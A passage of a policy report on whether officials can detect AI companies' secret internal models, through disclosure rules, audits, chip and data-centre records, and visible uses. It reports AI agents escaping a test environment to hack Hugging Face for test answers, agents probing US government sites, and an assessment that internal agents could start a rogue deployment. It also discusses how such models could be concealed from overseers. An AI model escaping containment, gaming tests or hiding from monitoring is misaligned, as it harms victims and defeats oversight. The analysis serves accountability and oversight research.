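Slow discovery and slow reporting need different remedies. Before the review, OpenAI apparently did not know it had anything to report, and only better monitoring would have helped. After 12 August its security team knew, so a legal deadline could have made a difference. If California's 15-day limit had applied, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but still 69 days after the breach. New York's 72-hour limit would have cut that to 57 days. But California's rule probably would not have covered an incident like this. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents.

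The first report was also incomplete. In its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By 29 September, it was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this only after sending the email, but for almost three weeks the government had an account that understated the breach.

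OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during training. This helped it tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* reports. A company that makes the effort can therefore shorten both parts of the delay quickly.

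Less is public about the timing of the American incidents. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used publicly available information from two SEC websites and the Census Bureau. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the agents also found developer keys for an Education Department data service and reposted public SEC information elsewhere online, and that OpenAI warned the agencies involved. Without the date OpenAI discovered each incident, we can't tell how much of the delay was slow reporting.

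Some information about these incidents came from outside the company. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found signs that OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI had not confirmed this when it made its disclosure.

OpenAI has also notified dozens of other organisations whose websites its models may have affected. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*, OpenAI sends a notice if a model may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website through misbehaviour. These notices go to the organisations affected, so a government agency receives one only if a model has affected its own systems. A notice may reveal that a capable internal model exists, but it is meant to explain an incident, not describe everything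 the model can do.

### Understating a model by accident

A company can also understate a model's capabilities in good faith, because test scores depend on the instructions and tools testers give the model, how long they let it reason before answering and how many attempts they allow.

These choices can greatly change a test's result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A tester who allows one attempt would report that the model nearly always fails, even though a research team that makes 50 attempts and can recognise a correct solution would nearly always get one.

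Charnock and colleagues point out that running a model with more compute can make it far more capable than its training compute would suggest. A company can afford to do this for its own research even when it would be too expensive for a product. Official tests that used an ordinary compute budget could then miss much of what the model can do inside the company.

Some tests are also too easy to show how capable a model is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees may have been right, but an outsider cannot repeat a staff survey the way they can rerun a test.

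All this makes it hard to prove that a company deliberately understated what its model can do. A company can test its model lightly and report the results honestly, and California's good-faith exemption would probably protect it. An official who suspected deliberate understatement would need evidence that the company knew of a better result, or that it had been unreasonable not to look for one.

### What could outsiders check?

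California already imposes liability for false statements. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use a company's published framework against it if a claim proves false. But liability takes effect only after someone discovers that a statement was false. Kwon and Casper, who suggest making executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting internal systems, accept that enforcement depends on detection. Liability also does little about a company that tells the truth but discloses almost nothing.

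More specific questions would make that strategy harder. The disclosure list that Charnock and colleagues published in April 2026 gives priority to four of them:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to its internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

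The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. If the law required answers, a company with a much stronger internal model would have to disclose the difference or break the law. But the company would still provide the answers and decide which changes were significant. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its models if no outsider could check its report.

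Auditors could compare a company's answers with its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on information from the company and mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, and Brundage and colleagues do not think Levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

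An auditor with access to compute records and staff might notice a large training run that did not match any model the company had declared. A stronger version of a declared model, made with a little extra training, would be much harder to spot. Either way, the auditor would have to trust that the records were complete. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic reviews. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and propose looking for ways to make auditors less dependent on those companies for payment.

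Evaluators who work inside a company can test its systems directly. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

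This kind of access lets evaluators try to draw out the model's full capabilities themselves instead of relying on the company's test scores. They will find it harder to establish that the model is the company's best. A company could show them its second-best model, but it would have to keep employees and internal records consistent with that story. Evaluators who stay for months and can speak freely to staff are more likely to notice a contradiction than those with only remote access to a model.

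The government may not learn the results of even a thorough evaluation. METR is a private organisation, and the companies took part in its work voluntarily. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that CAISI or the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, could receive sensitive reports from evaluators and others and pass them to agencies able to respond. Without such an arrangement, an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could know about a company's best model while national security officials did not.

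## What do chips, electricity and buildings reveal?

A company that wants to train a frontier model secretly has to buy or rent chips, power them and house them. Chip sellers, cloud companies, utilities and local officials keep records of this, and a government can ask them for those records without involving the developer. These records are good evidence of how much computing a company can do, but much weaker evidence of what it uses that computing for.

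### Who holds the records?

| Trace | Who holds the record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip designers, server makers, resellers, customs offices | How many chips a buyer received | Resale, and who uses the chips |
| Cloud contracts | The cloud provider and its customer | How much compute a developer rents, and for how long | The work the chips do, and any chips the developer owns itself |
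| Grid connection requests | Utilities and grid operators | How much power a site plans to use | Sites that generate their own power |
| Air-quality and building permits | State and local governments | Generators, turbines, number of buildings, sometimes the owner | Later changes of plan |
| Satellite images | Commercial satellite firms and intelligence agencies | Construction progress and cooling equipment | Who uses the building, and for what |
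| Thermal images | Whoever flies the drone or satellite | Whether the equipment is running | The purpose of the computing |

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, publishes its revenue but not how many chips each customer has. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware behind AI, estimates those numbers from company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Officials with legal authority could ask Nvidia for the invoices instead of estimating.

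The invoices would still leave a gap, because a chip's owner is often not its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. An official who counted only the chips Anthropic owned would badly underestimate what it could train. The official could correct the mistake by reading the cloud contract, but such contracts are often secret.

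Grid records have a different weakness because a utility might never learn of a data center that generates its own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that companies intend to generate power off the grid for the largest campuses they proposed in 2025. But gas turbines need an air-quality permit in the United States, so officials would find the evidence at the environmental regulator instead.

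### How do outsiders measure a data centre?

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres starts with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Researchers look for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the number of fans on each cooling unit.

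The fans matter because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch compared the size and fan count of hundreds of cooling products with the heat they can remove, and uses the result to estimate IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure.

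In September 2026, the largest AI data centre listed by Epoch AI was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, at about 946 MW. By 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed it second. The estimate for Colossus 2 had not changed, but the New Carlisle site that Amazon and Anthropic share had reached about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

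These figures have wide margins of error. Epoch expects an estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. Errors can be larger when researchers misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

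More sources narrow the range of power estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, including the substations, the gas turbines and the number of chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

The method also works without cooperation. Epoch AI has estimated the power and chips of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Its *AI data centers updates* records a cut in the power estimate from 184 to 170 MW in November. If a private group can do this for a site in China, a government can do at least as well at home, where it can also send an inspector.

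Small sites are the main gap in Epoch's database, which concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW or more. Epoch estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Some larger sites are also hard to measure. For example, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

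Even an accurate estimate of a site's power may not reveal who uses the site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the site's IT power at 237 MW but marks Google DeepMind's use of it as "speculative".

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^26 operations, five times the threshold in California's law. It has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100 in a common training format. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other, so assume the company gets 40% of their full speed. The run then takes:

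5×10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The run draws 150 MW if each chip uses 1.5 kW, including its share of the server and network. Epoch's formula gives a similar total of 148 MW if each chip's share of its server uses 1.3 kW and other computing equipment adds 14%. Cooling and other overheads would raise the site's demand to between 180 and 210 MW. The site would cost about $5.7 billion at Epoch's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

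A company could hardly build a new site like that unnoticed. The site would need permits, a large power supply and rows of cooling equipment, and it would be a significant expense even for a very large company.

The same run would be much harder to see inside an existing data centre. It would need only about a seventh of the capacity at New Carlisle. Epoch's margin of error for Colossus 2 is several hundred megawatts, more than the whole run requires. Epoch's estimates also cover only the power a site can draw, not the power it is drawing, and one site can run many jobs at once.

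If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate that Stix and colleagues take as their starting point, then after two years a company can get the same result with a ninth of the compute, or about 5.6×10^25 operations. This takes 16 days on the original 100,000 chips. The company could instead run about 11,000 chips for 145 days, drawing 17 MW, which is far below the size at which Epoch looks for sites. That many chips might fit into one of Amazon's hard-to-measure buildings.

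Unlike the first model, this second one would not count as a frontier model in California, because its 5.6×10^25 operations are below the state's threshold of 10^26, although it would be just as capable. It would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### How much do efficiency gains weaken the evidence?

The threefold rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. After two years of progress at the central rate, the 145-day run would take 18 days. It would take about 5 days at the fast end of the range and 44 days at the slow end.

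These are averages for methods that researchers have published or that outsiders could measure. A company with a secret improvement could do better, and outsiders could not correct their estimates for it. The errors would be largest under the automated research that Stix and colleagues describe.

Ranking two models by training compute can put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. OpenAI apparently got better results by giving a smaller model more of the later training that teaches it to reason. Epoch expected this to be a temporary departure from the trend, so larger training runs may still usually produce better models, but an official looking for a single undisclosed model cannot rely on that pattern.

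Running a finished model is even harder to detect than training it. A company that already serves millions of customers has buildings full of chips answering requests, and satellite images can't show whether those requests come from customers or the company's own researchers.

### Why does capacity still matter?

Hardware does limit what a company can do. With only 20,000 of the chips in the example, a company could perform about 2.5×10^26 operations in a year, half of what the first run needed. Officials could rule out a run as large as the first at most companies just by counting chips. This would help with a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to test. If it had very few chips, officials could give it a low priority, and if it suddenly rented 100,000, they would have reason to ask questions.

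The limit needs regular adjustment because of the efficiency gains. A fleet of chips too small for a frontier model in 2026 may be large enough in 2028. Capacity remains a useful guide to a company's total research effort for longer, though. Automated research needs chips to run the AI researchers and more chips to test their ideas, so a small fleet limits how much of it a company can do, however good its model is.

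Revenue and spending can also reveal a change in how a company uses its chips. If a company moved half its chips from serving customers to research, it would have to turn customers away, slow its service or rent more capacity. A listed company's quarterly reports would show a sharp drop in revenue, and its cloud providers would see any new orders. This evidence would be strong if the shift were large and sudden and the company's fleet of chips were not growing.

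But leading fleets are growing fast. Epoch finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company whose whole fleet grew at that rate would add 15% to its capacity in about six weeks. It could give all the new chips to a secret project without reducing service to existing customers. Its revenue would grow more slowly than it otherwise might have, but the slower growth could have many ordinary explanations.

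Governments also have legal powers that outside researchers lack. An agency with the right authority could demand the logs in which a company's software records how many chips each job used, how long it ran and which team ordered it. Biden's revoked reporting rule is a precedent for demanding this kind of information. A run on 100,000 chips for 145 days would stand out in any accurate log. But the company writes the log itself, and officials need a reason and a legal basis to ask for it.

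### How well do sales records track chips?

This assumes that officials know where the chips are. A hard test of this is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to customers including the Chinese technology group Alibaba. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China, where American law restricts their sale. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The case concerns export controls rather than a secret model, but it shows how well a government can track chips when it is determined to.

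The first count of Megaspeed's chips came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. At the end of 2023, it held only $5.7 million in cash. The hardware was worth about 800 times that amount, so anyone who compared the two figures would have wanted to know who was paying.

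In its inspections, Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, some 50,000 fewer than in the import records, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Most of the missing chips seem to be recent and powerful models, and Epoch estimates that their combined capacity equals that of about 111,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the entire fleet in the worked example, and enough to train a frontier model.

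A gap in the records does not prove that the chips left. Nvidia has said its inspections accounted for all of them. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes as charges brought*. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. After two years of official inquiries, there was still no count that everyone accepted.

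The dates show how slowly the records reached people who could act on them. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, give the government's own account:

- 2024: US authorities open an investigation.
- May 2025: Commerce officials ask Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.
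- 23 November 2026: Commerce moves to add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

Officials had to ask for these sales records, so they evidently did not receive them routinely. The supply of chips continued after Nvidia decided to stop selling. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports later shipments that Bloomberg found in import data.

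Sales records don't reliably show where chips end up, partly because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies. Distributors and server makers build the chips into complete systems, which makes individual chips much harder to trace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned*. The billing address may also differ from the place the chips are shipped. More than a fifth of Nvidia's sales were billed to addresses in Singapore, but chips shipped there brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

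Some of the best evidence came from records that weren't designed for tracking chips. Bloomberg found loan documents in which a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips as collateral. A public warranty database listed the rack's maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. e15's *Čipy Nvidia odeslali do Malajsie, skončily ale v Číně* reports that Gigabyte then traced serial numbers from the Shanghai site to shipments it had made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached China. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the equipment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026).

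Megaspeed is only part of a much larger problem. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of the diverted compute, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Trade data alone reveals little of this smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, and says this is almost certainly an underestimate.

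An American frontier developer is easier to track than a smuggler. It buys its chips legally, mostly from a few suppliers, and installs them at sites its own government can inspect. It also has little need to hide its purchases, because it can run a secret model on chips it bought openly. Smuggling matters more in the exceptional case where a company wants a second, uncounted fleet of chips, perhaps obtained through a foreign subsidiary or an obscure cloud provider.

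The rules that followed the Megaspeed affair would do little about that case. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. But the rule exempts American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. An American developer could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without creating a licence record. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also announced it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are. That would help officials find the chips but not learn what they were used for.

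### Could officials check what the chips are doing?

A government could require cloud providers to report large training runs. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The rule would not cover an American developer that rented chips from an American provider.

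*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for a broader role for cloud providers. Providers already collect data on how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they need it for billing and maintenance. The paper suggests that they could use such data to distinguish broad types of work, such as training a model and running one for users, without reading the customer's code or data.

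Cloud reporting would cover Anthropic and OpenAI better than it would cover Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which own large numbers of chips. Google would in effect be reporting on itself. Even an independent provider may hesitate to report a customer that brings in billions of dollars.

Power readings could roughly indicate whether a site is serving customers or training a model. Customers' demand rises and falls during the day, while a long training run needs steady power day and night. A utility with detailed meter readings might notice if a site that supposedly served customers began drawing constant power. But the company could easily explain the change, because it makes sense to run research jobs on idle chips overnight.

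A stricter approach would build the check into the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The company would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and match the fingerprints to the declared runs. A fingerprint that matched none of them would reveal an undeclared run. Inspectors would also repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the company's records were genuine.

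Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of a company's chips to have a good chance of detecting a secret run. If a company has a million chips and uses 11,000 of them, or 1.1%, for a secret run, a random sample of 300 chips has a 1 − 0.989^300, or about 96%, chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of the company's chips. It could miss a run on uncounted chips, which Megaspeed's records do not rule out in that company's case. The method also requires chip features that companies would have to develop and install, and that inspectors could trust.

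Shavit's system is designed to monitor training. If a company put an old model to a new use, such as running its research team, the model would still match a declared training run and the system would not flag it. To detect the new use, officials would need to know how the company divides its chips between customers and research, which is one of the figures Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose. According to Lau and colleagues, the latest version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

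If an inspector or auditor found an undeclared run on 11,000 chips, officials would know roughly how much compute it had used and when it had started. They would still have to test the model to find out whether it was the company's best system or a failed experiment.

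## Would using a secret system give it away?

A company has to use a hidden model to benefit from it, and most kinds of work produce something that outsiders can see. The more the company uses the model, the more evidence it leaves, but if it limits use to avoid detection, it wastes much of what it spent on the model.

Unusual results are rarely conclusive evidence of a secret system, because they can have ordinary causes. How much an official can infer depends on who can notice the results and how plausible the innocent explanation is.

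### Products and games

Releasing a model as a product is the most visible way to use it. Customers compare it with rival products within hours, and testing organisations publish its scores. But a company could sell the work a hidden model produces without offering access to it. Clients would see good work at a good price, which skilled staff or better tools could also explain.

In one case, an AI system played professional Go players anonymously for less than a week before its developer identified it, and many players had already suspected a computer. On 29 December 2016, an account called Magister, soon renamed Master, began playing professionals on the Go server Tygem, and it later moved to another server, FoxGo. It finished with 60 wins and no losses, including three wins against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Gu Li, another leading professional, offered 100,000 yuan to the first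 person to beat it. Players were suspicious because the account played about ten games a day with hardly any rest. On 4 January 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

The disguise lasted less than a week, but the player's identity was easy to guess in Go. Every game has a winner, professionals know how strong the best humans are, and the whole Go world had heard of AlphaGo. If a company used a hidden model to write software for clients, those clients would have no world ranking to compare it with. DeepMind also chose to reveal the secret.

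### Published science

AI companies published a series of mathematical results from unreleased models in 2026:

- 20 February: OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).
- May: an internal model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to OpenAI.
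- Around 1 August: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. They came from an internal version of Astra, about a month before its release. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but did not say how many attempts had failed.
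- September: OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.
- 6 October: OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it did not name.
- 20 November: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mills reports that he used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

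Mathematicians have not finished checking the October manuscripts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

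The Riemann proof has stronger support. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, too much for anyone to read. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this the closest thing to confirmation that anyone can offer for now. Mathematicians still have to understand the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

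A correct proof shows that a result is true, but not how capable the model is. To judge that, an official would need to know how much the human contributed, how much computing the model used and how often it failed. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. OpenAI says that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

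The main innocent explanation for such a result is a public model run with enough computing power. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on Navier–Stokes with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster said OpenAI reached its answer by the same route. OpenAI denies accusations that it used the two men's unpublished work. It reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 agents on the problem. If two experts were close to a solution with tools that anyone could buy, the solution alone was weak evidence of a much better secret model.

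Specialists can still notice what a company has not announced. Some of the questions in the October papers were very specific or ran against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. The mathematicians suggested that the model had chosen the problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question from Scientific American about this.

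The companies controlled when the public heard about these results. Alpöge found his proof late on Sunday 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing it, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. He published it five days later, the day after the company's stock market debut. In August, Anthropic had said it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. Even if Anthropic believed this at the time, someone who relied on it would have underestimated what the company's models could do by November.

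A company that wanted to keep its model secret could decline to publish the model's discoveries. It would lose prestige but little money, since theorems rarely earn any. Some discoveries are worth more unpublished, including flaws in cryptography like those Anthropic found with its Mythos model in July.

### Hacking

The victim of a break-in has a strong reason to investigate. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The agents escaped from the test environment and went looking for the answers to the test in Hugging Face's production database.

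Hugging Face found the intrusion and published a notice on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, which staff had worked out from a log of more than 17,000 events. They had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. They considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026).

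OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company linked the activity to the breach on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an attack by an AI agent without naming a developer. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the stronger of the models involved was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

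Outsiders saw the prototype's effects within days, but OpenAI itself publicly identified it. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment, so the public does not know whether investigators had traced the attack themselves. They had leads to follow, because the agents had used accounts on other online services, one of them as a relay, and those services could have handed over their records.

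The attack was also weak evidence of a hidden capability. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that Epoch AI already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on benchmarks and expert assessments. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, also took part. Without OpenAI's admission, an investigator could reasonably have blamed a criminal using a public model.

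Counting chips would probably not have singled out the prototype either. CyberScoop reports that it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that only a few employees used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it was responsible for most of the attack.

A company that broke into networks on purpose could be more careful by using fewer agents, working slowly and renting servers under another name. But it would be committing a serious crime, and a single mistake could bring police with search warrants.

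Using a secret system to look for flaws in the company's own software is much safer, because there is no victim. Outsiders would see some of the results if the company reported flaws in other firms' products. After the July attack, OpenAI reported several flaws to the maker of Artifactory, a program its agents had exploited to reach the internet. A software maker that suddenly received many reports of hard-to-find flaws from one AI company would have reason to wonder how that company's staff had found them. The AI company could credit a talented security team or a better way of using a public model.

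### Trading and persuasion

Trading leaves detailed records with brokers and exchanges, and regulators can ask for them. But regulators mostly look for manipulation and insider trading, and good forecasts are legal. Either skill or luck could plausibly explain a profit.

The longer a fund earns high returns, the less plausible luck becomes as the explanation. Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much this excess return varies from year to year. A rough test for skill is whether the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years is greater than 2. A fund with a ratio of 1 needs about four years to pass, while a fund with a ratio of 3 needs about five months. A regulator watching thousands of funds would need a stricter test, because some would pass by chance.

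Even then, the regulator would know only that the trader was good. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm. Outsiders knew the returns were extraordinary but not exactly how the fund made them. A listed AI company would have more trouble explaining large trading profits, because they would appear in its accounts. It could trade through a separate fund, but then it would have to trust the fund's managers with the secret.

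Persuasion can be even harder to notice. People who are persuaded see only an argument, and they can usually give their own reasons for changing their minds. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers said that no user had suggested the comments came from AI, and the forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them.

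That experiment was small. A company trying to swing an election would need to send far more messages, and the platforms might notice that many accounts were acting together. If its lobbyists instead used a hidden model to prepare for a meeting with a senator, nobody in the room could tell, because the lobbyists would just seem well prepared.

### How Britain used Ultra without exposing it

Known cases are a poor guide to careful concealment, because if a company has used a hidden model discreetly, the public has probably never heard about it. In the known cases, DeepMind and the mathematicians wanted credit for their results, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when the company had not intended them to.

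Ultra is a well-documented example of using a secret source discreetly. It was the British name for intelligence from enemy messages decrypted in the Second World War, mainly those enciphered on German Enigma machines. If Allied forces had kept appearing at the exact convoy positions given in secret messages, Germany might have changed its ciphers and Britain would have lost its source.

Britain's special liaison units carried decrypts to a small number of commanders, who were generally not supposed to act on one unless the enemy could believe the information had come from somewhere else. The British often provided a cover story. Before attacking a convoy in the Mediterranean, they would send an aircraft to fly within sight of it, so the crews would report that a plane had found them. Early in the war, they disguised decrypts as reports from an invented spy called Boniface.

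German officers did become suspicious. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had the security of his communications investigated more than once. The investigators concluded that Enigma was safe and looked to spies, radar and other causes to explain the losses. The codebreakers still could not read the Atlantic U-boats' messages for most of 1942, because in February the boats began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor.

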